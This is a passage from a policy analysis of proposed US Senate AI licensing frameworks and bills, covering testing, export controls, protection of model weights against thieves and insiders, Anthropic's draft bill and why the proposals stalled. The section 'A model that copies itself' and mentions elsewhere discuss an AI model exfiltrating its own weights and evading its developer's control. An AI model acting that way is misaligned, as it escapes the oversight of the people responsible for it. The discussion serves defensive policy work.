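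A better argument for open models is that American restrictions would not stop foreign developers from publishing theirs. Dally told the senators that if people could not create models in the United States, they would create them elsewhere. A licensing requirement can cover foreign companies that sell to Americans, and S. 5616 would have applied to any covered model accessible to users in the United States. But American officials cannot make a foreign laboratory take down a file, and they cannot find every American who has downloaded it. Both frameworks would therefore have restricted American developers of open-weight models more than their foreign competitors.

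Small open models are a separate problem for licensing. Smith asked the senators to imagine a university researcher who builds an open-source model that does only four things well, one of which could help create a new virus. He said this was why Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centers, so that open models could run there without causing such harm. But someone who wanted to make a virus would run the model elsewhere. The Romney group's threshold would have missed the researcher's model. Blumenthal and Hawley's category of high-risk situations might have covered it, but only if an official had already recognized the danger.

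### Tests and the people who run them

At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said that Congress was not nearly ready to write a bill that "looks like somebody designed it on purpose". He was talking about how little senators knew about AI, but a regulator would have had a similar problem. Smith wrote in his testimony that developers can often find the limits of a frontier model's abilities only in practice, such as through controlled releases to users. For example, he told Hawley that Microsoft hadn't expected a reporter to spend two hours trying to break its Bing chatbot. A government examiner might not have foreseen this either.

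Aviation supports the case for licensing less than Smith and Blumenthal suggested. Blumenthal pointed out that after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, airlines around the world looked to the United States to approve the redesigned plane. But the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the original plane too, after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and the crashes killed 346 people. The agency also had decades of experience and agreed engineering standards, which an AI regulator would have lacked.

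The best reply is that someone has to decide whether to release a model, and without a license the developer decides, using the same imperfect tests and with a great deal of money at stake. Under a license, officials could also allow for what the tests miss by first approving a model for a limited group of users and widening access if nothing goes wrong, much as drug trials start with a few volunteers. The Romney group's tiers would have suited this approach well, although the senators did not describe moving a model from one tier to another.

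Lack of expertise would have affected the two designs differently. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, officials could have checked whether a company had a testing program without knowing how to test a model themselves. That would have been easier, but it would have invited the box-checking that Hartzog described. Under the Romney group's framework, officials would have had to decide whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, which is much more useful but also much harder. Limiting the review to four risks would have made it more manageable, because testing for discrimination, threats to privacy and harm to children as well would have required many more kinds of expertise.

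By 2026, testing was good enough to support some licensing decisions about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Examiners can repeatedly test a model on a copy of a real computer system and count how often it breaks in. OpenAI relied on its own evaluations when it restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. A government office could have made the same decision under the Romney group's tier for vetted customers.

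Biology is much harder to test because a test has to measure what people can do with a model, and studying people is slow and expensive. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, about 5 percent of the novices with a model succeeded. If a new model doubled that rate to 10 percent, a trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two percentages. Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. No developer or regulator is likely to run a trial more than five times as large for each new model, so officials would have to rely on written tests and the judgment of biologists.

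A licensing law could still settle what regulators should do when the evidence is weak, by placing the burden of proof on the developer, and it would require them to explain their standards. President Trump's administration has a process for reviewing frontier models before wider deployment, but by September 2026 it had shared only an outline with a handful of technology companies and had not published the details, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter asking for the criteria, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court to get the document. While the criteria are secret, developers can't prepare for the review and the public can't tell whether officials treat companies equally.

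### Control of computing

Dally thought governments would struggle to control AI development. He told the senators that "no nation, and certainly no company, controls a chokepoint to AI development", and that foreign customers who could not buy chips from Nvidia would buy them from somebody else. He also pointed out that the weights of even very large models fit on a large USB drive. Nvidia, his employer, sells chips to AI developers around the world, so it had a strong interest in persuading Congress not to restrict them.

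The USB drive argument works for copies, since anyone can carry a finished model across a border in a pocket. It is a poor argument about training, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a power supply that can't be moved that way. Smith told the same hearing that the United States led the world in AI chips, cloud infrastructure and the models themselves. A government that wants to know who is training the most capable models can therefore start with a small number of suppliers, though it has much less chance of finding out who is running a copy.

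Ossoff asked how anyone could control a small, dangerous model once it was on an offline device. Hartzog answered that tracking AI perfectly would require unprecedented surveillance and would still fail. He was right, but neither framework proposed perfect tracking. The Romney group's customer checks were closer to the way banks identify their customers. Smith also used the bank comparison, saying that banks' checks don't stop all money laundering but had done "a lot of good" over 30 years.

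The objection barely applies to Blumenthal and Hawley's license, which did not depend on compute. It applies more to their export controls. The Romney group's license depended on a compute threshold, so it would have weakened as training became more efficient.

### Harms already happening

The Romney group's license was limited to four risks, so it would have been almost irrelevant to concerns about discrimination, surveillance or deepfakes. A model can pass every test for weapons and still help an employer reject job applicants unfairly. Hartzog made the main criticism of this approach in testimony seven months before the group published its framework. He argued that the harms of AI were "real, significant, and becoming both entrenched and normalized by the day", and listed threats to civil rights, privacy, elections and work.

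Smith gave the best answer to this. Discrimination in mortgage lending is already illegal, he wrote, so the government should enforce that law when a bank uses AI to evaluate loan applications. He also expected agencies such as the FDA to judge AI within their own fields, because moving every decision to one new agency would make no sense. This approach works only where a law already exists and somebody enforces it, and Hartzog thought there were several practices that no law covered.

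Licensing models before release is also poorly suited to most such harms. An official examining a general-purpose model can't know which employers will use it or how they will treat the results. Rules for the employers, with a right to sue, would address the harm more directly. Blumenthal and Hawley included rights to notice and human review for this reason, and those parts of their framework could have worked without a license. Present harms are therefore a good argument for passing other laws alongside the Romney group's license rather than broadening it.

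### Where the developers stand now

OpenAI's recent proposals look different from the license that Altman suggested in 2023. The company published a blueprint for federal law in June 2026, and the first of its three main proposals was "reverse federalism," which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2025, Amodei asked for a national transparency standard "so that emerging risks are made clear to the American people", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The company then endorsed California's SB 53, arguing that powerful AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. By June 2026, it had gone further, arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to "block or deter" models that pose a significant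 risk of catastrophic harm, with safeguards against misuse of that power. It also proposed fines tied to a company's global revenue, with higher fines for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

In October 2026, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft omits two of the Romney group's four risks, chemical and nuclear weapons, and adds loss of control, a risk that MIRI had asked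 in 2024 to have covered.

The draft answers several of the older objections to licensing. Anthropic's June framework, on which the company based the bill, would cover only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Small companies would be exempt, even those with dangerous models. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers and their models regularly, so the government would not have to do all the testing itself. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

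The developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would still have an incentive to please the developer, who might hire someone else next time if they found too many problems. A public agency could remove most of that incentive by assigning evaluators to companies and collecting the fees.

Anthropic's bill would let a developer release its model unless the government stopped it, so it would not create a license. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own. The bill would make the government prove that a model is dangerous, whereas Hartzog had wanted companies to prove that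 their systems would not harm people.

The word "imminent" makes that especially difficult. Suppose evaluators estimate that a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone cause a pandemic within two years, and that the pandemic would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, which is 200 times the bill's threshold of 50. A judge could still reasonably decide that a 1 percent chance over two years is not an imminent risk. Under the Romney group's framework, officials could have refused the license for insufficient safeguards.

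Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers had, according to CNA. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan that would let the government halt deployment of dangerous models.

Anthropic had a recent reason to want a judge involved. On June 12, 2026, it cut off access to two of its models because of restrictions under American export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Washington had kept two models off the market for 19 days without any AI licensing law. A statute like the ones the senators outlined in 2023 and 2024 could at least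 have specified in advance what evidence officials needed, how long they could take and how a company could appeal.

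## How would the proposals have protected model weights?

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have restricted where American companies could send their models, but it included no cybersecurity requirement, and export restrictions do little to prevent theft. The Romney group's framework included a half-sentence cybersecurity requirement, which the group expanded into Section 7 of S. 5616.

Model weights are worth stealing because nearly all the expense of a model comes before it is finished. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy would cost an estimated half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, so $1,000 would buy about 150 million words. By the time the Romney group published its framework, the weights of at least one leading model,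 Meta's LLaMA, had permanently leaked, and arguably those of a second, from the French company Mistral.

### A ban on transfers

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would use export controls, sanctions and "other legal restrictions" to keep advanced models and hardware from China, Russia and other adversaries. Export controls would require a company in California to get permission before sending weights to Shanghai, but they would not stop a hacker there from copying the weights from the company's servers. Sanctions could punish whoever used the stolen model but would not recover it.

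Export controls may deter some insiders, because an employee who carries weights to a foreign competitor risks prosecution under export law as well as trade secret law. But export law will usually not apply if the employee sells the weights to a buyer in Texas.

The omission is odd because both senators knew about the problem. They had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak three months earlier, and Amodei had asked them at their July hearing to secure the models on his company's own servers. Perhaps they assumed companies would protect such valuable property without being told, but a company acting only in its own interest will spend too little on security, because it suffers only part of the damage when its weights are stolen. If the thief uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer the rest.

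Blumenthal and Hawley also did not say whether publishing weights counts as a transfer. Anyone in China can download a published model, so a strict reading would have barred American companies from releasing advanced open-weight models.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration later wrote a rule much like the one Blumenthal and Hawley had outlined. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which took effect on January 13, a week before Biden left office. Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

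The rule added model weights to the list of controlled exports. A company would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to any country if training the model, including later fine-tuning, took at least 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Officials would have refused licenses by default for all but a specified group of destinations. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on certain chips under American export jurisdiction.

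BIS exempted published weights from its license requirement, along with any closed model that had taken less computing to train than the most powerful published one. If a company had published a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, its competitors could have exported closed models trained with 4 × 10^26 without a license. This is sensible because restricting a weaker model achieves little when anyone can download a stronger one. But a newer closed model could easily be more dangerous than an older open model that took more computing to train.

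When BIS issued the rule, it believed that no existing model met the threshold. xAI released Grok 3, which did, the next month.

The control on weights never had any practical effect. On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The administration complained that the rule stifled innovation, added paperwork and treated dozens of friendly countries as "second-tier". The announcement does not mention model weights, so the control on them seems to have been dropped because it was part of an unpopular rule about chips.

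BIS formally withdrew the rule only in November 2026, in a new rule that mainly restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. The new rule took effect on November 19, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). It applies to data centers that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. It counts a customer as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The Romney group's customer checks in S. 5616 would instead have treated a Chinese developer's Delaware subsidiary as American.

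### Export controls by letter

In June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export law directly to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Its June 12 letter required a license before any foreign person could use them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it cut off access for everyone.

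A second letter, on June 26, exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

The episode shows that export controls can quickly cut off customers, but the controls did not make the servers where Anthropic kept the weights any harder to break into. Nationality is also a poor test of who might steal a model, because a rule based on it would restrict a loyal Canadian engineer but not an American who had decided to sell it.

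### Half a sentence on theft

The Romney group's framework, as published by the U.S. Senate, would have required developers to "adhere to cybersecurity standards to ensure models are not leaked prematurely or stolen". The word "prematurely" makes sense because the group's license would have allowed open-weight release for low-risk models. A developer planning to publish its weights would still need to keep them secret until officials had evaluated the model, because a licensing decision would come too late if the weights had already leaked.

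The group placed this duty under the heading for development and did not mention security under deployment. A company may run a model on its own servers for years after release, and the weights remain as valuable to a thief as they were during training. The senators probably meant protection to continue after release, but a bill would have had to make that clear.

Security was also apparently not a condition of the license. The evaluation would "only consider" safeguards against the four risks, so officials could have had to approve a model that refused every dangerous request even if they knew the company kept its weights on an unprotected server.

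The test could arguably be read more broadly. MIRI's warning that safety training is easy to undo applies to stolen weights as well as published ones, so an official might have decided that safeguards were not "sufficient" if a thief could easily steal the model and remove them. That would have been a sensible policy, but the word "only" and the separate clause on theft both count against this reading. Making adequate security a condition of every license for a closed model would have been better.

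The entity might not even have known about the unprotected server, because the group wrote only that developers "could be required" to report on their security.

### Section 7 of the Romney bill

S. 5616 would have given the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) the job of working with the National Security Agency, NIST and the new Commerce office to "develop or identify" standards for protecting "model weights and other sensitive information". CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to follow the standards and report that they had done so, and the Commerce office could have set up ways to check.

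CISA and the National Security Agency were a good choice because they know far more than the Commerce Department about how foreign governments break into computers. The bill also let CISA draw on existing joint government bulletins about cybersecurity. These could have included *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from CISA and foreign partners that was available by spring 2024.

"Other sensitive information" is harder to protect than weights. Weights are a file whose copies a company can count, while the knowledge of how to train a better model is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways of stealing this knowledge and notes that a short conversation can be enough to give some of it away.

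The section also set no deadline for CISA to write the standards, although the bill gave officials a year for most comparable tasks. CISA would have been under some indirect pressure, since the under secretary had a year to create procedures for reporting on the standards, which would have been useless without them. But the secretary of commerce could set timelines only for companies' duties, not for an agency in another department. All of the bill's $50 million was for the Commerce office, so CISA would have had to pay for staff from its existing budget. It could have adopted existing standards within weeks or taken years, and developers would have had no standard to follow until it acted.

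### Would it have covered unreleased models?

The definition in S. 5616 covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States". Even if a court had read this wording broadly enough to include models intended for American users, the definition would still have left out a model that a company never plans to release, such as one it uses only to speed up its own research. Such a model may be the company's most capable and the most attractive to a foreign government.

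The bill defined a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" and applied its red-teaming standards during development and training, which suggests that the sponsors wanted wider coverage. A court might also have counted a company's own employees as "users". But a company could still have argued that the bill did not cover an internal model.

The definition includes open-weight models, and Section 7 does not exempt them. Read literally, the section would have required a developer to safeguard weights it had just published. CISA could have avoided this absurd result by writing standards that stop applying once weights are published. RAND likewise sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that anyone can download.

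### What if a developer ignored the standards?

A developer that ignored CISA's standards would have risked the bill's daily fines and a court order. It is less clear whether officials could also have stopped the developer from releasing its model.

In a review, the under secretary would have had to "ensure" that the developer was complying with every requirement of the bill, including the security standards. But the power to prohibit deployment covered only the bill's five risks, which did not include poor security. The under secretary could have argued that a powerful hacking model on a poorly protected server was itself an unmitigated cyber risk, or the attorney general could have asked a judge to delay the release until the company complied. The second option looks safer, because the bill would have allowed "appropriate relief" to enforce any of its requirements.

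Blocking a model's release would also have been an imperfect penalty for poor security, because the company would still have the weights and a thief could still take them. To make the weights safer, an order would have to require the company to fix its security or move the weights somewhere secure.

A bigger gap is that the bill did not require companies to tell the government about a theft of model weights. Developers would have reported on how they were following the standards, but a company could have followed them all and still had its weights stolen. The Romney group's framework has the same gap. Blumenthal and Hawley wanted developers to have programs for reporting adverse incidents, but did not say whether those incidents included theft.

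### What a standard might contain

RAND published its report on securing weights in May 2024, a month after the Romney group's framework. One of its authors was Jeff Alstott, who had asked the Senate in September 2023 to make developers protect their models from theft. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

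| Level | Attackers | Examples of measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for login, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of security |
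| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, eight independent layers |

If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of getting past any one layer of security, and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting past two is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), and past four it is 0.16 percent. But if one administrator's password opens all four layers, an attacker who gets that password can get past them all.

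A large model's weights fit on a USB drive, as Nvidia's Dally had told Blumenthal and Hawley's hearing, but they are still a very big file, so SL4 limits how fast data can leave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and a device lets out only 100 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 230 days, but the same connection could carry more than 15,000 words of answers every second. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would badly disrupt legitimate use without stopping thieves.

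### A thief and an insider

Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a frontier model from a company at SL2. The group finds an engineer who has an outdated media program on her home computer and uses a flaw in the program to take over the computer. (The 2022 breach of the password company LastPass started in a similar way.) The thieves wait until she logs in to work and then act through her account.

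SL2 has already blocked some easier routes. The weights aren't on her computer, and the thieves couldn't use her password without her physical security key. But she has now logged in, so if her account can read the weight files, the thieves can too. The company's logs will record the copying, though the record may be more useful to the police afterward than to the company.

At SL3, the engineer would work with the model through a program designed to prevent copying. Sensitive requests would need another person's approval, and automated monitoring would look for unusual activity. The thieves would have to find a flaw in that program or compromise a second employee.

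Now suppose a competitor has offered the engineer money to steal the weights herself. She does not need to hack anything. SL2 isn't designed to stop her, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. The SL3 measures work against her for the same reason they work against the criminals, who were pretending to be her. Unlike them, though, she knows which colleague approves requests without reading them.

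A company can reduce that risk by giving fewer people access. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless access was limited to a few dozen people or fewer, but others considered such a limit unnecessary or impossible.

Section 7 does not specify which of these attackers the standards should stop. CISA could have required every developer to meet a standard like SL2, which would not have stopped an engineer from stealing the model. The senators worried about "adversarial nation state regimes", and defending against them would require at least SL4. RAND thought SL5 was not yet possible in 2024 and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

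Companies probably still needed much stronger security. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one person's guess. The speaker noted that companies do not publish their security levels, which gives a regulator good reason to ask for them.

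Even strong security can fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

A standard therefore needs to cover detection and response as well as prevention, so that the company learns from early failed attempts to steal the weights before many more follow.

### A model that copies itself

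MIRI wanted outside auditors to check that developers were meeting the Romney group's cybersecurity standards. The bill allowed the Commerce office to verify compliance but did not require it to. Audits matter more for security than for many other rules, because a company that believes it is secure may not know otherwise until someone competent tries to break in.

MIRI thought that models in 2024 were unlikely to be able to copy out their own weights, which it called "self-exfiltration". But it wanted the industry to adopt stricter standards well before tests showed that models could do this, because the infrastructure to prevent it could take a long time to build.

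Many defenses against thieves would also help here, as MIRI acknowledged. For example, a limit on outgoing data applies no matter who is trying to send it. Unlike a hacker, though, a model doesn't have to break in. It already runs on the company's machines, where it may have permission to write code and use other systems, so it resembles the engineer more than the criminal group. It can also work at any hour, and if a company runs thousands of copies, each one is a potential insider.

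S. 5616 directs CISA to protect weights without specifying from whom, so CISA could have written standards against self-exfiltration. The bill's sponsors did not mention this danger, so CISA would have had to identify it on its own.

### Giving the weights to the government

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, has no cybersecurity standard for developers. It would require them to hand over material the secretary of energy requests for testing, which "may include" the model's weights, code and training data, according to the Senate text.

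Officials have a good reason to want the weights. With their own copy, they can remove the safeguards and test what a thief could do with the model, without relying on the company to set up the test fairly. They can also try attacks they would rather not reveal outside government.

But every extra copy gives thieves another target, and RAND lists less secure copies among the common ways around a good security system. If a company's copy and the government's each had an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least one would be stolen would be 9.75 percent. The department might also hold models from several companies, so one successful break-in could expose most of the country's leading models. Government ownership doesn't guarantee safety, and RAND counts several American intelligence agencies among the organizations that have suffered severe breaches.

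The bill does not require officials to treat the weights carefully. It sets no standard for storing them and no date for deleting them, and it does not specify whether the independent assessors could have copies. Officials would presumably be careful anyway, because the Energy Department has guarded nuclear secrets for decades and the bill requires classified testing. The Romney group's bill did require procedures to protect sensitive information that companies sent to the government.

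The secretary could avoid much of the danger by testing models on the developers' own servers, since S. 2938 requires companies to provide weights only on request. Congress could make this the default and allow a transfer only when a test requires one. It could also require the department to protect any copy at least as well as the developer does, although that standard would be weak if the developer's own security were poor.

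### What developers have to do now

In July 2023, before either framework appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The promise was voluntary and set no minimum standard, but it covered unreleased models and insider threats. S. 5616, introduced 17 months later, did not make clear whether it covered either.

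Biden's executive order required companies to report how they protected model weights, until Trump rescinded it. A company with poor security could have complied by describing that security accurately. The Romney group's standards would have required improvements.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against people inside and outside the company. The law does not require a particular level of security, so a company can choose a modest one, but it can be fined up to $1 million for a violation of its own rules. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Under this rule, they would not have to report that a foreign government had copied a model and kept it for later use.

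New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

The European Union comes closest to what the Romney group wanted. Its AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for the physical infrastructure they run on. The law presumes that a model falls into this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Romney group's threshold, so a model as large as GPT-4 would be included. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, or about 300 days of fines at the highest rate in S. 5616.

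The word "adequate" is as vague as anything in the Senate frameworks, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds some detail. Developers that sign it have to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying out its own weights, within five days.

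## Why did neither framework become law?

Congress never voted on either framework, and neither of the bills that followed had become law by December 2026. Some causes are documented, such as the lack of a bill for most of the 118th Congress, while others, such as the effect of lobbying, are inferred.

At the hearing on September 12, 2023, Blumenthal told senators that "there will be regulation" and said he aimed to introduce legislation by the end of the year, according to IAPP's *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation*. Quartz (2023) reported the more ambitious goal of passing a law by then. He and Hawley introduced no comprehensive bill before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

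Blumenthal and Hawley introduced one short bill in June 2023 that would have denied AI companies the protection of Section 230, an idea they repeated in their framework. In December 2023, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected.

The Romney group wrote a full bill but introduced it too late, 15 days before the Congress ended and Romney retired. The U.S. Senate text of S. 5616 records its introduction on December 19, 2024, and its referral to the Commerce Committee. The American Institute of Physics, which tracks science legislation, lists no action after the introduction on its page for the bill, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*.

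| Proposal | Published or introduced | Committee | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 8, 2023 | None, though its authors led a Judiciary subcommittee | A hearing |
| S. 3312, a lighter bill from other senators | November 15, 2023 | Commerce | Committee approval |
| Romney group's framework | April 16, 2024 | None | Public comments |
| S. 5616 | December 19, 2024 | Commerce | Referral to committee |
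| S. 2938 | September 29, 2025 | Commerce | Referral to committee |

### Sixteen months without a bill

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework did not become law in that Congress because the senators never turned it into a bill. Their reason is less clear, but most likely they had agreed on headings and not on details. A bill would have had to define "sophisticated", decide what an unlicensed company may not do, design a new agency, and settle who could sue whom. Blumenthal and Hawley were far apart politically, and could easily have agreed that AI companies should be liable for harm but disagreed about the details of the law.

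Republican John Thune of South Dakota and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota introduced their own AI bill, S. 3312, ten weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework, so lack of time is a poor explanation for why neither framework became law.

The Romney group took eight months to turn its framework into a bill, but even an earlier start might not have been enough. The Commerce Committee approved another AI bill, S. 3312, on July 31, 2024, 259 days after its introduction, according to the dates in Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024*. At that pace, if Romney and his colleagues had introduced a bill instead of a framework on April 16, 2024, the committee would have approved it on December 31. They would have needed a bill in 2023 to have a realistic chance in that Congress.

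### The wrong committee

Blumenthal and Hawley led a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, which let them hold hearings but gave them little control over a licensing bill. The Senate sent S. 5616 and S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee, where neither Blumenthal nor Hawley had a seat. The Romney group was slightly better placed, because Moran sat on Commerce.

The rivalry between the committees was visible from the start. In September 2023, while Blumenthal's subcommittee was taking testimony on the framework, senators on the Commerce Committee were holding their own hearing on transparency and risk in AI, IAPP reported.

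A bill covering all five of the framework's headings would have crossed even more committee jurisdictions. Judiciary handles civil lawsuits, Commerce handles consumer protection, and Banking handles export controls. Each chair would have wanted changes, or at least a say. Overlapping jurisdiction probably slowed Blumenthal and Hawley, though the evidence is procedural. It doesn't explain why they failed to introduce a bill at all, since a senator can introduce a bill on any subject, regardless of committee.

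### Schumer's working group

Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had his own process for AI, run through the working group that Romney and his colleagues wrote to in April 2024. In its roadmap, published a month later, the group asked Senate committees to work out when testing before release should be required, and left the legislation to them. It did not recommend a license. Its best-known recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion on developing AI and on safeguards, and "there was little follow up", according to the Associated Press's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026).

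Any committee could still have taken up licensing after the roadmap. But Schumer controlled the Senate floor, and his group had studied AI for a year without recommending a licensing requirement.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame Schumer's closed-door process. He held nine forums where technology executives could speak to senators without the press or public present. Hickok and Rotenberg argue that this left people with little understanding of the proposals or of why Congress needed to act. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

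The closed forums explain little about why neither framework became law, though they were a bad way to make policy. Blumenthal and Hawley held their hearings in public, with published transcripts and considerable press coverage, and their framework still did not become law. Hickok and Rotenberg also had a stake in the argument, because they had written to Schumer in June 2023 to object to the forums.

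### A lighter bill that also failed

The failure of S. 3312, a much weaker bill, is the best evidence that the frameworks did not fail simply because licensing was too strong for the Senate.

Senator John Thune wanted a law that would "limit government intervention", as he put it in his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024). His bill would have regulated AI by its use, with the strictest rules for "critical-impact" systems. The Commerce Department could have set testing standards for these systems, but only after sending a five-year plan to Congress and to an advisory committee drawn from industry. Companies would then have certified their own compliance, and would not have needed an official's approval before releasing a model. They could also have applied for exemptions. A company that found it was breaking a standard would have had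 to tell the department and propose a fix.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2024* (2024) had eight sponsors, four from each party. On the day the committee with jurisdiction approved the bill, Thune asked Schumer for a floor vote "as soon as possible". But the committee did not report it to the Senate until December 18, 2024, 140 days later and one day before Romney introduced S. 5616. By then there was almost no time left for a vote in either chamber.

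S. 3312 had bipartisan sponsors, light duties and committee approval, but it still expired with the 118th Congress. Licensing made the two frameworks harder to pass, but dropping it would not have been enough. The failure of S. 3312 also makes it hard to blame Republicans alone, since Democrats controlled both the committee and the Senate floor.

Thune's lighter bill, S. 3312, may also have hurt the frameworks, because a Republican who wanted to do something about AI could support it and avoid the argument over licenses. But S. 3312 and the Romney group's framework dealt with different problems, and a senator could have supported both.

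### Who was against it?

Cruz was the most important opponent in the Senate. He blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill, and in a March 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he and former Republican senator Phil Gramm accused Biden of wanting to restrain AI. They preferred the hands-off approach that the Clinton administration had taken to the internet in the 1990s. As the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, Cruz would have strongly influenced how his party treated any licensing bill there.

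Cruz did not stop S. 5616, though. When the bill reached the Commerce Committee, Democrat Maria Cantwell of Washington was still the chair, and she had 15 days, including Christmas, to act on it. Cruz took over the committee in January 2025, after the bill had expired.

Republicans also controlled the House, so a licensing bill that passed the Senate would have had little chance there. The House's bipartisan task force on AI published its report on December 17, 2024, two days before Romney introduced his bill. The task force recommended an incremental approach that relied on existing agencies to regulate AI in their own fields. A new office to review frontier models fit poorly with that approach.

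Companies disagreed about licensing. Microsoft supported it and Altman had suggested it, but IBM told senators in September 2023 to support open innovation rather than a licensing regime. Companies that publish their models' weights, or build products on open models, had the most to lose from licensing.

The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to more than 450 in 2023, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times the $260,000 it spent in 2023. These figures indicate how much companies cared about the outcome but reveal little about which outcome they wanted, because lobbyists must disclose the subjects they work on but not which side they take. Some of the money may have been spent lobbying for a licensing requirement.

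### The fellows in Congress

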